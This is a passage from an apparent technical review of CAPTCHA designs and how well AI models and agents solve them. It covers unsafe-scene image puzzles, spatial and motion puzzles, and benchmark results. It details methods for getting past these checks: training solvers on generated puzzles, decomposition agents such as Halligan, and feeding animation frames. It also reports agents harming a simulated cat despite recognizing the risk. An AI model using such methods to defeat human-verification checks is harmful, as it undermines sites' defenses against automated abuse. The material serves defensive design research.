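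But it doesn't make them hard to solve. If the story gives people enough clues to choose the suitcase, a model can usually use the same clues. Writing such a story is also at least as hard for a language model as reading it. A site could use a better model than the attacker has, but the attacker's model might still be good enough to understand the story.

The designer could test each story on current models and keep only the ones the models get wrong. Suppose a model writes 1,000 stories, and 20 of them don't support the intended answer because the model made a mistake. A second model reads them all and misunderstands 10 of the sound ones. If its answers to the 20 faulty stories also differ from the intended ones, the designer keeps 30 stories, 20 of them faulty. People would have to check all 30 to find the 10 good ones, and a different model might solve those.

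None of these variants restores the asymmetry that distorted text once had. A word-meaning puzzle may still keep simple spam programs out of a small forum if nobody has written a solver for it. Hernandez-Castro and colleagues warned that such a puzzle would fail once it became popular or protected something valuable. Language models make obscurity a weaker defense, since the program that answers one forum's 22 questions can answer the next forum's without changes.

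## Puzzles that ask which scene is unsafe

In an unsafe-scene puzzle, the visitor sees several clear pictures and chooses the one in which someone could get hurt. Like the word puzzles above, it depends on meaning, but its generator may also have to turn a description into a picture. A solver might find that extra step hard to reverse.

Nobody appears to have published a CAPTCHA that asks which scene is unsafe, or tested one on both people and programs. The closest design is probably the Aesthetic CAPTCHA, which *Using Aesthetic Judgements to Distinguish between Humans and Computers* (2017) outlined. It shows nine pictures and asks for the ugly one, such as a rotten apple among more pleasant objects. Researchers have tested vision-language models on many pictures of hazards, mostly to find out whether robots and monitoring systems would notice danger. Their results give some idea of how well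 a program would solve an unsafe-scene CAPTCHA.

### What the visitor has to work out

A solver that can only name objects can't distinguish a safe toaster on a kitchen counter from a dangerous one on the rim of a full bath, because both are toasters. It has to detect where the toaster is relative to the water and predict that it could fall in while someone is bathing. It also has to account for how careful people expect someone to be. Most people would call a scene safe if it showed a cook chopping onions, even though the cook could lose a fingertip, but unsafe if a toddler were holding the knife.

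Some earlier work judged pictures for wrongdoing instead of danger. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Zero-shot Visual Commonsense Immorality Prediction*, trained a classifier on more than 13,000 written scenarios, such as "I punched my friend", each marked as moral or immoral. They used CLIP, which represents a sentence and a matching picture by similar lists of numbers, so the classifier could judge pictures after training only on text. They tested it on 2,172 pictures they collected from the web and compared its judgements with those of 172 people.

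Some of the categories, such as drowsy driving, are dangerous, while others, such as fare evasion, are wrong but physically harmless. A test of immoral or offensive content therefore can't replace a test of hazard recognition. The method would still help an attacker, because a solver could learn about hazards from sentences, without labelled pictures.

In other tests, the danger comes from combining a picture with a request. *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) pairs a rooftop view with a message asking for encouragement to go to a new world. Neither is harmful alone, but together they suggest that the user is thinking of suicide. An unsafe-scene puzzle has no such message, so the danger has to be visible in the picture.

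### Photographs that people have labelled

The simplest generator picks from photographs that people have labelled safe or unsafe. As with other picture databases, this works only while attackers don't have the labels.

Photographs of hazards are also scarce. Animal shelters took millions of pictures of cats and dogs, but few people photograph a toaster beside a full bath, and staging real dangers could get someone hurt. *TSHA* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a test of household hazards, combines existing photo collections, frames from home videos and pictures that 20 volunteers took of ordinary rooms. It adds AI-generated pictures for rare or severe hazards, such as open flames or water near electricity.

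If a CAPTCHA's safe pictures were mostly photographs and its unsafe ones mostly AI-generated, a program could pass by detecting AI-generated pictures, without recognizing danger. Similarly, file size alone gave some help in telling the cats from the dogs in Asirra.

### Drawing the picture from the answer

A generator can avoid these problems by choosing the answer first. It picks a position in the grid for the unsafe scene, writes a caption such as "a tea towel hanging over a lit gas ring", and has an image model draw it. It writes harmless captions for the other positions. Every visitor gets new pictures, so copying old ones doesn't help much.

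At least one large website has used pictures that appear to be AI-generated in its CAPTCHAs. In 2023, people using the chat service Discord had to find a "Yoko", a cross between a snail and a yo-yo, according to Vice's *Captcha Is Asking Users to Identify Objects That Don't Exist*. The company hCaptcha ran the puzzles, which were about objects, not danger.

Researchers make hazard tests in a similar way. *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026) describes videos based on injury records from American hospitals and a language model's list of accident causes. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, also began with hospital records, then had one model write scenarios and another turn them into short videos.

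In *Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision–Language Models*, Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) measured how often an image model's pictures show what the text describes. With ordinary captions for 20 dangerous laboratory scenarios, only 35% of the pictures matched, because the model left out important objects or put them in the wrong places. When a language model first turned each scenario into a scene graph, a structured list of the objects, their condition and the relations between them, 85% matched. With a sample of only 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 97%.

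An 85% success rate would still be a problem for a CAPTCHA. Even if every safe picture came out right, 15% of four-picture puzzles would show no hazard. People would have to guess on those, so they would pass at most about 89% of the time.

### Can a program reverse the drawing?

Chakraborty and colleagues also tested how much harder hazards are to recognize in a picture than in text. They gave models either the scene graph as text or the picture, and asked whether the laboratory was hazardous. They scored the answers from 0 to 100 by F1, which combines precision (the share of reported hazards that are real) with recall (the share of real hazards that the model reports). The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 96 from the text and 86 from the picture. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94 and 62.

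Drawing the scene made the hazard harder for programs to recover, somewhat as bending letters once made text harder for them to read. But training removed much of the difficulty. After the researchers trained a small two-billion-parameter model on 841 of the pictures, its score on new ones rose from 35 to 81.

Drawing a believable hazard, unlike distorting letters, requires a model that has learned what the objects look like and how they fit together. Image models learn this from pictures paired with descriptions, and vision-language models train on the same kind of material. If a better image model draws the towel and the flame more clearly, they also become easier for the vision-language model solving the puzzle to recognize.

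The instructions given to the image generator can also leave clues in the pictures. Chakraborty and colleagues asked the image model for a clean, compliant laboratory in the safe scenes and gave it different instructions for the unsafe ones. A solver trained on such pictures might just learn to choose the untidy laboratory.

One remedy is to keep the scene the same and change only the dangerous detail. In *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026) made 60 pairs of pictures that differ only in one small region, such as a traffic light changed to red. Their image editor had also changed pixels elsewhere, so they pasted the edited region back into the original picture.

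In a CAPTCHA, this would create an even easier clue. If three kitchens were identical and the fourth differed only by a towel over the flame, a program could find the odd one out by comparing pixels. The generator would also have to make a harmless change to each of the other pictures, such as replacing a kettle with a fruit bowl.

### Who checks the pictures

Someone has to check that the unsafe picture shows the intended hazard and that the safe ones don't accidentally contain one. If people spent five seconds checking each picture, a site that served 10,000 four-picture puzzles a day would need about 56 hours of checking daily.

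A model can check the pictures instead, but it may remove the most useful ones. Chakraborty and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro, which kept 1,207 of 1,970 pictures. It agreed with human annotators only 63.2% of the time, and it rejected some correct pictures because it missed fine details, such as a tear in a glove. A CAPTCHA designer would want to keep those pictures because they are hard for programs. Gemini 3 Pro's score of 86 may also be too high, because it helped select the pictures it was tested on.

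A program may be much better at checking a puzzle than at solving it, because the checker knows the answer. For *HomeSafeBench* (a separate project from the similarly named one above), Yao, Wen and colleagues (2025) had a program create 3,042 possible hazards by placing objects in simulated homes according to rules, such as paper next to a stove. They told GPT-5.5 which hazard to look for, showed it ten views of each, and had it discard those that were unclear or unconvincing, which left 580. A person reviewed 116 of these and found no errors. When GPT-5.5 had to find hazards without being told what they were, its F1 was only 30.8.

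That difference would be useful for a CAPTCHA, but much of the difficulty in this test came from searching. The model had to explore a room in at most 20 steps, and GPT-5.5 spent 58% of its actions turning on the spot. A four-picture puzzle doesn't require this searching, because everything is already in view.

An attacker could also get some of the checker's advantage by asking a model about each possible hazard in turn. Yu and colleagues sorted indoor hazards into 64 types, so checking four pictures would take 256 questions, or far fewer if each question covered several types.

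### How often people agree

The human pass rate depends on whether visitors share the designer's idea of danger. Suppose a puzzle has nine pictures and the visitor must click every unsafe one. If each label matches a visitor's judgement 97% of the time, and mismatches are independent, all nine match only 76% of the time (0.97^9). For 95% of visitors to pass, each label would have to match 99.4% of the time.

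An agreement rate of 97% is realistic. Yu and colleagues had two people audit a sample of their questions and answers. One found fault with 1.1% of the answers and the other with 4.3%. At those rates, the first auditor would pass a nine-picture puzzle about 91% of the time and the second about 68%. Visitors might agree less often because, unlike the auditors, they would not see the official answers.

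The designer could drop pictures that people disagree about, but finding them takes many raters. Suppose people agree with the label 99% of the time on half the pictures and 95% of the time on the rest. If the designer keeps only pictures whose label five people all agree with, the pass rate on nine pictures rises from 76% to 77%. With 20 people, it rises to 82%.

Jindal and colleagues had five people rate each video and required at least 60% agreement, so a label could stay in the test even if two of the five disagreed with it. They also removed videos in which the raters differed too much about the last moment when someone could have prevented the injury.

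People can agree much more closely about obvious hazards. *Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on simulated household scenes, each with an instruction for a robot. In one scene, a cat sits in the path of a microwave door that the robot is told to close. Three people judged 376 scene-instruction pairs, and all three agreed with the intended answer every time.

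Even when a puzzle shows plain hazards, customs can affect which scene people consider unsafe. A cyclist without a helmet looks ordinary in the Netherlands but careless in Australia, where the law generally requires one. Parents also disagree about when a child is old enough to use a sharp knife. Jeong and colleagues noted that moral judgements can vary with culture and situation, and chose categories they thought common sense would clearly condemn.

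Asking for the most dangerous picture, instead of every unsafe one, would avoid some disagreements. Someone who worries about the cyclist's missing helmet would probably still choose the toaster by the bath. But it would also make guessing easier, because a random click on one of nine pictures passes 11% of the time, while random guesses pass only 0.2% of the time if the visitor has to judge all nine.

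### How models do on related tests

These tests measure different things, so their scores can't be compared directly.

| Test | Task | Model results | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jindal and colleagues, September 2025 | Identify the likely injury | Three leading models averaged 92.3% from text; accuracy was lower from video | Five raters set the labels |
| Yu and colleagues, 2026 | Decide whether an indoor scene contains a hazard | 90.6% for the best untrained model | No human score on the same questions |
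| Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026 | Decide whether a laboratory picture shows a hazard | Best F1 of 86 | People checked a sample of the pictures |
| Yao and colleagues, version with 2026 models | Explore a simulated room and report hazards | Best F1 of 34.7 without special training | One person had an F1 of 98.0 on 50 tasks |
| Chang and colleagues, November 2026 | Decide whether an instruction is risky in the scene shown | Ten of twelve models called more than 87% of hazardous cases risky | Three people agreed on every case |

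Only Yao and colleagues report a separate score for a person doing the same task as the models. The large gap between the person and the models is the best evidence that people are still better at finding hazards, but part of that gap comes from the difficulty of exploring the room.

The yes/no questions from Yu and colleagues are closer to an unsafe-scene puzzle. They tested 22 models, most from 2025 or earlier, and accuracy varied widely. Gemini 2.5 Pro got only 33.9% right, worse than flipping a coin, perhaps because it labeled too many ordinary rooms unsafe. Training on about 65,000 questions raised the accuracy of a small three-billion-parameter model from 71.4% to 90.8%.

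That model also improved from 63% to 96% on questions with four possible descriptions of one picture. Some of the improvement may have come from learning how the researchers wrote their questions. When the model had to describe hazards in its own words, its score rose only 2.4 points with human graders, compared with 10.4 with an AI grader. This is a problem for anyone who wants a reliable safety inspector, but an attacker can use patterns in the questions as well as real knowledge of hazards.

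Chang and colleagues tested the newest models and found that Claude Fable 5.2 called 93.4% of the hazardous cases risky, GPT-6 Astra 89.0% and the cheaper Gemini 3.8 Flash 98.9%. Some of the instructions revealed the danger in words, which made the task easier than judging a picture alone. For this question, the researchers used only hazardous cases, so a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%.

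For a CAPTCHA, the missing false-alarm rate matters a great deal. Suppose a program flags the unsafe picture with probability *h* and each of the three safe ones with probability *f*. It then chooses at random among the pictures it flagged, or among all four if it flagged none. If its judgements are independent, its pass rate is

*h*(1 − (1 − *f*)^4) / (4*f*) + (1 − *h*)(1 − *f*)^3 / 4.

With *h* at 95%, the pass rate depends heavily on how often the program sees danger where there is none.

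| False alarms on safe pictures | Pass rate on the four-picture puzzle |
|---|---|
| None | 96% |
| 10% | 83% |
| 20% | 71% |
| 50% | 45% |

The small model that Yu and colleagues trained would pass about 81% of the time if it correctly classified 90.8% of safe pictures and 90.8% of unsafe ones. This estimate is rough because a CAPTCHA would use different pictures. A solver that looked at all four pictures together might do better, because it would only have to pick the most dangerous one.

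Clicking every unsafe picture in a grid of nine would be harder for that model, which would get all nine right about 42% of the time. People who agree with each label 97% of the time would pass 76% of the time. The model is small, and a better one would narrow this 34-point gap. Even 42% is far above the 1% at which Bursztein and colleagues considered a CAPTCHA broken.

The twelve models that Chang and colleagues tested did much worse when they controlled a robot. Of the hazardous runs, 37.4% ended in simulated harm, and in about half of those the model never mentioned the victim or the hazard. For instance, when asked about the risk, GPT-6 Astra recognized that closing the microwave could hurt the cat, but it hit the cat with the door when told to close the microwave.

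This doesn't help a CAPTCHA designer much. Many of the robot failures seem to have happened because the models focused on the task and didn't check for danger. In an unsafe-scene puzzle, finding the danger is the task, so the puzzle is closer to the direct question, which the models usually answered correctly.

Current models would therefore probably pass a puzzle with obvious household hazards much too often for it to work as a CAPTCHA. The evidence is weaker for road scenes, since these tests mostly show homes and laboratories.

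### Obvious hazards and subtle ones

A designer could look for hazards that models still miss. Yao and colleagues found that models were especially poor at detecting objects that might fall and dangers to children. The best F1 scores for models without special training were 13.8 for falling objects and 16.6 for dangers to children, while the person scored 95.7 and 100. In the robot tests by Chang and colleagues, models refused only 6.7% of the tasks that created a risk of poisoning, such as putting a closed medicine bottle within a baby's reach. They refused 54.7% of the tasks that created an electrical hazard.

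Puzzles built around such hazards might have a real success gap for a while, but a visitor looking at small pictures on a phone may miss the hazards too. In the pairs made by Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues, the edited region typically covered 2.65% of the picture, which is a patch about 49 pixels across in a 300-by-300-pixel thumbnail. The smallest edit would be about 18 pixels across, which may be too small for many people to notice a cracked helmet or a warning on a packet.

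Making details smaller may also fail to address why models get these puzzles wrong. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues tested three open models on whether a request was safe in the scene shown. The models wrongly classified 78 unsafe pictures as safe, but in 61 of those cases they correctly answered a separate question about the telling detail. For example, they correctly identified a red traffic light but still answered that it was safe to cross. These tests combine a picture with a request, so they are only indirect evidence about unsafe-scene puzzles. If models fail at those puzzles for the same reason, better reasoning about the details they already detect could improve their results, and smaller details would mainly make the puzzles harder for people.

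Training can also reduce the gap on subtle hazards. Yao and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model in one set of simulated homes and tested it in another. Its F1 score rose from 6.9 to 31.4 on dangers to children, and from 18.7 to 45.3 overall, which put it ahead of every larger commercial model they tested. They released the training data to help others build better safety inspectors, but anyone writing a puzzle solver can also use it.

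## Reasoning and movement puzzles made by a program

Ordinary 3D graphics software draws objects exactly where a program puts them. The program can place a red cube and a blue cone, create a puzzle that requires finding the cube to the left of the cone, and look up the answer in its own list of objects. Image models, however, often draw something different from what the caption describes, so someone has to check their pictures.

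This also avoids the flaw in the 17 × 23 puzzle, where the generator worked out the answer from the same information it gave the visitor. Here the generator uses its list, and the visitor gets only the picture. But a solver that rebuilds the list from the picture can answer as easily as the generator did. Making the question more complicated therefore adds little security, and most of the difficulty has to come from rebuilding the list.

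### Tencent's objects and the 2021 attacks

The Chinese company Tencent appears to have been the first to use such a puzzle on a live service. Its Visual Turing Test shows 10 to 20 three-dimensional objects, including shapes, letters, digits and Chinese characters. The visitor reads an instruction and clicks the right object. Some instructions concern colour or shape, and others concern position. Others require knowledge that isn't in the picture, such as which two characters have opposite meanings.

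Tencent's designers attacked their own puzzle and passed only 4.7% of the time. A program that could find the objects and click one at random would pass 5 to 10% of the time when there is one right answer, so the low figure may be due more to a weak attack than to a strong puzzle.

In 2021, Gao, Gao and colleagues reported two much better attacks in *Research on the Security of Visual Reasoning CAPTCHA*. For the first, they trained a neural network on 10,000 labelled puzzles to predict where to click directly from the picture and instruction. It passed 67.3% of the time and took less than 0.05 seconds per puzzle. Five of the researchers took less than a day to label all 13,500 of the Tencent puzzles they had collected.

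This network passed 83.6% of puzzles about English letters and 78.5% of those about plain shapes, but only 32.9% of those about Chinese characters. Most of its failures on Chinese characters involved meanings, pronunciations or other facts that the picture didn't show.

The second attack rebuilt the generator's list. One part of the program found the objects, another identified their colours, shapes and characters, and a third turned the instruction into a series of steps. For "the letter B left of the big cone", the program would find the big cone, keep only the objects to its left and pick the B. It looked up facts about Chinese characters in an online dictionary. It solved 88.0% of Tencent's puzzles, and between 86.2% and 98.6% of similar puzzles from three other companies.

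Gao and colleagues also tried longer instructions, such as asking for a cone to the right of another cone that was to the left of a cube. After some extra training, the first network solved 45.0% of puzzles that mentioned two other objects and 42.3% of those that mentioned three. The longer instructions made the puzzles harder for the network, but they would presumably make them harder for people too, and the network's pass rates were still far too high for a CAPTCHA.

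### Turning objects in the mind

In *Spatial CAPTCHA*, Kharlamova, He and colleagues (2025) tried to make the picture harder to interpret. Their seven kinds of puzzle have visitors do things like fold a flat pattern into a solid, use shadows to work out where the sun is, or imagine a scene from another position. A program generates each puzzle in six steps.

1. It draws random settings, such as the number of objects and their angles, to suit a chosen level of difficulty.
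2. It builds the scene as a set of coordinates and works out the right answer from them.
3. It makes wrong answers by changing the scene slightly, for instance by using the wrong viewpoint.
4. It rejects scenes in which objects overlap, important parts are hard to see or more than one answer is right.
5. It draws the pictures.
6. It packages them with a question and a set of possible answers.

The generator has each object's coordinates, so it can rotate the object with a few multiplications. The solver has to recover the object's shape from a flat picture before it can do the same.

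In October 2025, the best of ten models, OpenAI's o4-mini, solved 31.0% of 1,050 puzzles, only slightly better than the 21.4% expected from random guessing. Given three tries at each puzzle, it solved 10.3% of them every time. A solver that knew the answers to about 9% of the puzzles and guessed the rest would get very similar scores.

Claude Opus 4 passed only 7.1%, well below the guess rate. A model that simply couldn't picture the scene should have done about as well as guessing, so something else probably went wrong, such as the format of its answers.

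The human result is harder to interpret. Sixty people worked on a subset of 70 puzzles, with 30 seconds for each. Kharlamova and colleagues report a score of 89.5%, but a puzzle counted as passed if at least two people got it right. If ten people had guessed at random on each puzzle, the score would have been about 66%. The paper also gives a human pass rate of 99.8% in a comparison with other tests. Neither figure measures how often one visitor to a site would pass, so the size of the success gap is uncertain.

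### Models without special training in 2025

Three other groups tested general-purpose models on wider collections of puzzles that year. Many of these puzzles weren't made with answer-first generation, but they help show what the models found difficult.

In the tests by Luo and colleagues in May 2025, where the best agent scored 40.0%, designers or an image model made the pictures and people supplied the answers. All nine agents failed the same nine of the 20 kinds of puzzle, including counting dice, sliding a piece into a gap and clicking icons in order. In one puzzle, the agent using o3 made a sensible plan but kept clicking near the middle of a path instead of at its end. In another, it correctly identified the task as lining up a piece but couldn't work out how far to drag it. It also tried to match objects by reading file names and the page's code instead of looking at the pictures.

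Wang and colleagues tested seven model set-ups without a browser, giving them the pictures and instructions from 18 of these 20 kinds of puzzle. The models replied with a number, a choice or a pair of coordinates. The average pass rate was 42.3% with the original instructions and 43.4% with more detailed ones. GPT-5 did best, at 60.7%.

Success rates differed widely between kinds of puzzle. The average was above 40% on 11 kinds, mostly ones that involved recognizing or matching things, and GPT-5 typically needed tens of seconds and less than ten cents for each success on these. The average was below 20% on six other kinds, and the expected cost of a success was ten to a hundred times higher.

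The models' written reasoning shows some of what went wrong on the harder puzzles. In one, GPT-5 had to add up the numbers on the top faces of some dice. It explained the rule correctly, listed a number for each die and got 92, but the correct answer was 69. Its addition was right, so it had misread the dice, possibly by counting side faces too. In another puzzle, it described following a green path to its end and then gave coordinates about 700 pixels away.

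Wang and colleagues used these weaknesses to redesign a puzzle that asked visitors to select an animal. The new version asked them to click within 15 pixels of every visible eye. GPT-5's pass rate fell from over 95% to zero, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 still passed 23.3% of the time and an open Qwen model 20.0%. The researchers argue that people would find the new puzzle easy, but they don't report a human pass rate for it, and an eye in a small picture on a phone could be hard to hit that precisely.

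Their argument that tools can't correct a model's misjudgment of a picture holds if the model looks at the whole picture once, but a solver can divide up the work. They describe two such solvers from 2025: Oedipus, which breaks a puzzle into smaller steps before calling on a language model, and Halligan, which plans its actions in a browser and had high success rates on widely used CAPTCHAs. Their own scores therefore measure models used alone, and a determined attacker could do better.

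Wu and colleagues found a similar spread across 20 kinds of puzzle. Pass rates were above 96% on simple ones and as low as 2.5% on some that needed movement or several steps of reasoning. These figures seem to come mainly from a small model they trained on each kind of puzzle, though they also tested larger models without this training.

GPT-4o passed 78% of puzzles that involved choosing squares in a grid, whether it was allowed two tries or five. On a puzzle that asked for the two misplaced tiles in a picture of nine, it passed 1% within two tries and 1.5% within five. Two random guesses would have passed about 5.5% of the time, because there are only 36 possible pairs of tiles. The model was repeating its mistakes, so a calculation that treats tries as independent would overestimate how much a second or third attempt at the same puzzle helps.

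### Puzzles designed to stop agents

By February 2026, newer models could pass many of these older puzzles. In Bingo, for example, the visitor sees a grid of symbols and has to swap two of them to complete a line. Only two of the nine agents passed it in May 2025, but Liu and colleagues found that newer models passed it 80 to 90% of the time. One agent wrote out the contents of each row, which reduced the puzzle to a short search through the possible swaps, and then clicked the two squares.

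Liu and colleagues therefore designed 27 new kinds of puzzle around tasks models were known to do badly, such as combining evidence over time, judging depth, counting and dragging accurately. Programs generate 25 of them along with their answers. Visitors might have to follow a die as it rolls along a path, count shapes behind a semi-transparent cover or assemble a jigsaw whose pieces are moving.

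One kind of puzzle uses structure from motion, which means working out a solid shape from how its parts move. A simple generator could work as follows.

1. It picks a solid shape, such as a cylinder, and scatters dots over its surface.
2. It turns the shape slightly for each frame of an animation and draws only the dots.
3. It makes more animations, some from the same shape and others from dots that move differently.
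4. It puts them in a grid, stores which ones show the same shape and asks the visitor to select those.

Any single frame looks like a patch of scattered dots. The shape appears only when the dots move, because their speed depends on their depth. If a dot is a distance *z* in front of the axis the shape turns around, it moves sideways by about *zφ* when the shape turns through a small angle *φ*, in radians. Dots in front of the axis move one way, dots behind it move the other way, and dots level with it hardly move. One frame shows each dot's horizontal and vertical position, but the visitor needs at least two frames to judge its depth.

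People see the shape without calculating anything. Computers can calculate it using the same principle that software has used for years to build 3D models from ordinary video. But a program needs frames taken close together to tell which dot is which.

In another kind of puzzle, visitors count holes. The generator might pick a B, which has two holes, an A, with one, and a T, with none. It draws them, stores the total of three and prompts the visitor to type the number. GPT-5.2 failed all five of these puzzles, and Gemini 3 Flash failed all 20. Models also failed all 140 attempts at hole-counting puzzles in the tests by Wang and colleagues, where they only had to reply with a number.

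Yet a much simpler program can count holes in a clean picture. It colours in the background from the edges, then counts the patches of background that the colour hasn't reached. In 2008, Yan and El Ahmad used enclosed loops in much the same way to tell letters from arcs in Microsoft's CAPTCHA. A puzzle isn't secure just because a vision-language model fails it, since a CAPTCHA has to resist every available program, including any that a model writes itself. The designer could add clutter to confuse the simple program, but then the security would depend partly on distortion again.

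People took 31 seconds per puzzle on average. GPT-5.2 had the best pass rate among the models, at 5.9%. More computing helped only a little. Gemini 3 Flash passed 0.6% of puzzles on its lowest reasoning setting and 3.2% on its highest.

### How far the 93-point gap can be trusted

The gap between 98.8% and 5.9% is the largest among these tests, but it is partly a result of how Liu and colleagues chose the puzzles. For each kind of puzzle, they made a pilot set, usually of 20, and kept the kind only if Gemini 3 Flash passed fewer than 30% and people passed more than 90% of a sample of ten. The other models weren't used to choose the puzzles, so their failures are better evidence that the puzzles were hard for models in general.

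GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were so slow and expensive that the researchers gave them only five puzzles of each kind. The 5.9% is eight passes out of 135, which is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 11%. The results for single kinds are much weaker evidence, because a model with a true pass rate of 45% would still have about a 5% chance of failing all five puzzles.

Everyone in the main test had a background in computer science and no time limit. Eight people without that background passed 85.2% of the time. The lowest score among them, 66.7%, came from someone in their eighties, while two people aged between 10 and 20 each passed 88.9% of the time. If 85.2% is closer to what an ordinary site would see, the gap is still wide, at about 79 points, but about one visitor in seven would fail the first puzzle.

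Some of the puzzles would also be slow to load. The animations for one structure-from-motion puzzle average 7.7 megabytes, and a jigsaw made of moving noise takes 9.2 megabytes. The researchers suggest giving lighter puzzles to people with poor connections. If attackers could claim to have a poor connection, they could avoid the animated puzzles.

### Seeing, clicking and the test set-up

Liu and colleagues attribute most of the failures to problems with interaction, such as pressing Submit when the puzzle requires dragging. If that were the main cause, agents should have done better on puzzles that only required typing an answer. The following pass rates are grouped by type of puzzle and averaged over the kinds in each group. Some kinds belong to more than one group.

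| Group | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 27 kinds | 5.9% | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| Six with a typed answer | 3.3% | 3.3% | 0% |
| Three jigsaws, which need dragging | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Ten with animations | 0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| The other seventeen | 9.4% | 4.5% | 4.7% |

The models did no better on puzzles with typed answers than they did overall. Claude Opus 4.5 did best on a jigsaw with still pieces, which it completed three times out of five, so dragging wasn't always an obstacle. So on most of these puzzles, the models probably failed because they hadn't found the right answer.

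The filter makes this comparison less certain, because the researchers would have dropped any kind of typed-answer puzzle that Gemini 3 Flash could easily solve. The typed-answer puzzles that remained had to be hard for some reason other than dragging, so the table can't show how much dragging adds to the difficulty of puzzles in general.

The tests from 2025 also suggest that operating a browser may be part of what makes some puzzles hard for AI. Luo and colleagues tested agents in a browser, and none passed the puzzles about matching coordinates, connecting icons or ignoring a misleading instruction. When Wang and colleagues let models reply directly, the average pass rate on each of these was above 40%, though some of the improvement must come from newer models and from trying more than one puzzle of each kind. GPT-5 failed every dice-counting puzzle even though it only had to give a number.

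For the animated puzzles, the test set-up may matter most. At each step, the agent received one screenshot of the page and a description of its buttons and other parts. It could take another screenshot later, but a step could last minutes, and GPT-5.2 sometimes spent up to an hour on one. A person watching the same puzzle saw smooth movement. The models' near-zero scores can't show whether they can interpret motion, because they never received it in a usable form. An attacker could record the animation and give the solver consecutive frames.

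Instructions made a large difference for one puzzle, Red Dot, in which dots appear briefly and the visitor has to click enough of them in time. Without a hint, Gemini 3 Flash passed 15% of these puzzles. The researchers then had a stronger model read the code behind each kind of puzzle and write a hint about how to approach it. With the hint for Red Dot, Gemini 3 Flash passed every one. It could clearly detect the dots and control the mouse well enough, but had lacked a good strategy.

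The hints made little difference on the other kinds of puzzle. The average over all 27 kinds rose from 3.2% to 6.4%, and Red Dot accounts for the whole increase. But if a site chose among the 27 kinds at random, a solver that could do only Red Dot would pass 3.7% of the time. That is above the 1% at which Bursztein and colleagues counted a CAPTCHA as broken, so the site would have to remove any kind that a solver could do.

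Changing the agent framework, the software around the model, had a smaller effect. Claude Opus 4.5 passed none of the 135 puzzles with one framework, two with another and six with a third. In the main results, it passed four with the second framework, so some of these differences could be chance.

### Results from June 2026

*HLL* reports newer scores, from June 2026, on ten kinds of puzzle closer to those on real websites. The puzzles include sliding a piece into a gap, clicking icons in order and restoring a picture by swapping tiles. The researchers tested eight models as agents, first on a clean page where only the final answer counted. They then made five of the puzzles harder, for example by requiring more precise dragging. For eight of the puzzles, they also ran a version that checked the agent's actions.

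| Model | Clean page | Harder versions | Actions checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 62.0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8% | 24.0% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 37.0% | 26.3% |

The first column shows how quickly models had improved. No agent passed the sliding puzzle that Luo and colleagues used in May 2025, but Claude Opus 4.6 passed 98.25% of the sliding puzzles in *HLL* and 97.75% of the puzzles that required dragging a missing jigsaw piece into position. It passed only 55.5% of the puzzles that required clicking icons in order, but GPT-5 had passed a similar puzzle just 10% of the time in 2025. The comparisons are rough because the sets of puzzles differ, but the changes are too large for that to be the only explanation.

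On the five kinds of puzzle that had a harder version, Claude Opus 4.6's average score fell from about 98% to 62%. However, *HLL* gives no human pass rate. Smaller slider handles and tighter limits make a puzzle harder for people too, so the success gap between people and AI could have grown or shrunk.

The drop in the last column has a different cause. When the test checked actions, an agent that moved the slider to the right place could still fail if the record showed a sudden jump instead of a continuous drag. Claude Opus 4.6 could usually find the right position, but it fell from 98.25% to 10% on this puzzle because of how it moved the slider. A later section covers checks of this kind on real websites.

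Cluttered pages caused less trouble. When the researchers surrounded the puzzle with other content, some of it designed to mislead, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 90.0% to 79.2%, while GPT-5.4's stayed at about 70%.

All eight models are older than the ones that Chang and colleagues tested on household hazards in November 2026, so these scores probably underestimate what a current agent can do. The 5.9% from February and the 31.0% from October 2025 probably underestimate it even more. People clearly outperformed the models of the time on those puzzles, but a site that wanted to use them now would first have to retest them with current models that receive the animations as video and can write their own programs.

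## Solvers that train on the puzzles, and distortion aimed at neural networks

Most of the models in the previous section had never trained on the puzzles they attempted. An attacker can train a solver on them, because a program that makes puzzles also makes labelled training examples, as was the case with distorted text.

In *CaptchaMind* (May 2026), Wang, Liu and colleagues trained a solver on eight kinds of puzzle, including adding up dice and sliding a piece into a gap. Their generator made 16,000 training puzzles, 2,000 of each kind, and 1,600 test puzzles. When 50 people tried to tell the generated puzzles from screenshots of real CAPTCHAs, they were right 51% of the time, about the same as guessing. An attacker could therefore probably make realistic practice puzzles without a site's code.

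The solver was a seven-billion-parameter vision-language model. It first learned to imitate correct solutions to half the puzzles, then attempted the other half and was rewarded for doing well. Rewarding only correct answers teaches a model very little if it rarely finds one, so Wang and colleagues also rewarded part of its reasoning. The model drew boxes around the parts of the picture it considered relevant. The generator had recorded where the relevant parts were, so a program could check the boxes and reward the model for finding at least half of those parts.

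The solver passed 68.1% of the test puzzles after the first stage and 82.9% after the second. Among methods that hadn't trained on these puzzles, Halligan did best with 54.7%, and GPT-5 passed 33.6%. Wang and colleagues don't give a score for their model before training, so the effect of the first stage is unclear.

They used the reward for boxes only on the two kinds of puzzle that the model had learned worst. On one, which asked for every picture of a certain object, the model's pass rate rose from 14% to 71% in the second stage. It reached 54.5% without the reward for boxes, so ordinary practice with feedback accounted for most of the improvement.

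### One solver for twenty kinds of puzzle

In September 2026, Zhang, Fan and colleagues released 50,000 puzzles in *CAPTCHAARENA*, of the same 20 kinds that Luo and colleagues used in 2025. They ran a stored solution to each puzzle in a browser and kept the puzzle only if the page accepted the answer. They then trained a nine-billion-parameter model, CaptchaAgent, to solve all 20 kinds by looking at the screen, clicking, dragging and typing.

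| Who attempted the 4,000 test puzzles | Pass@1 |
|---|---|
| The model before training | 11.4% |
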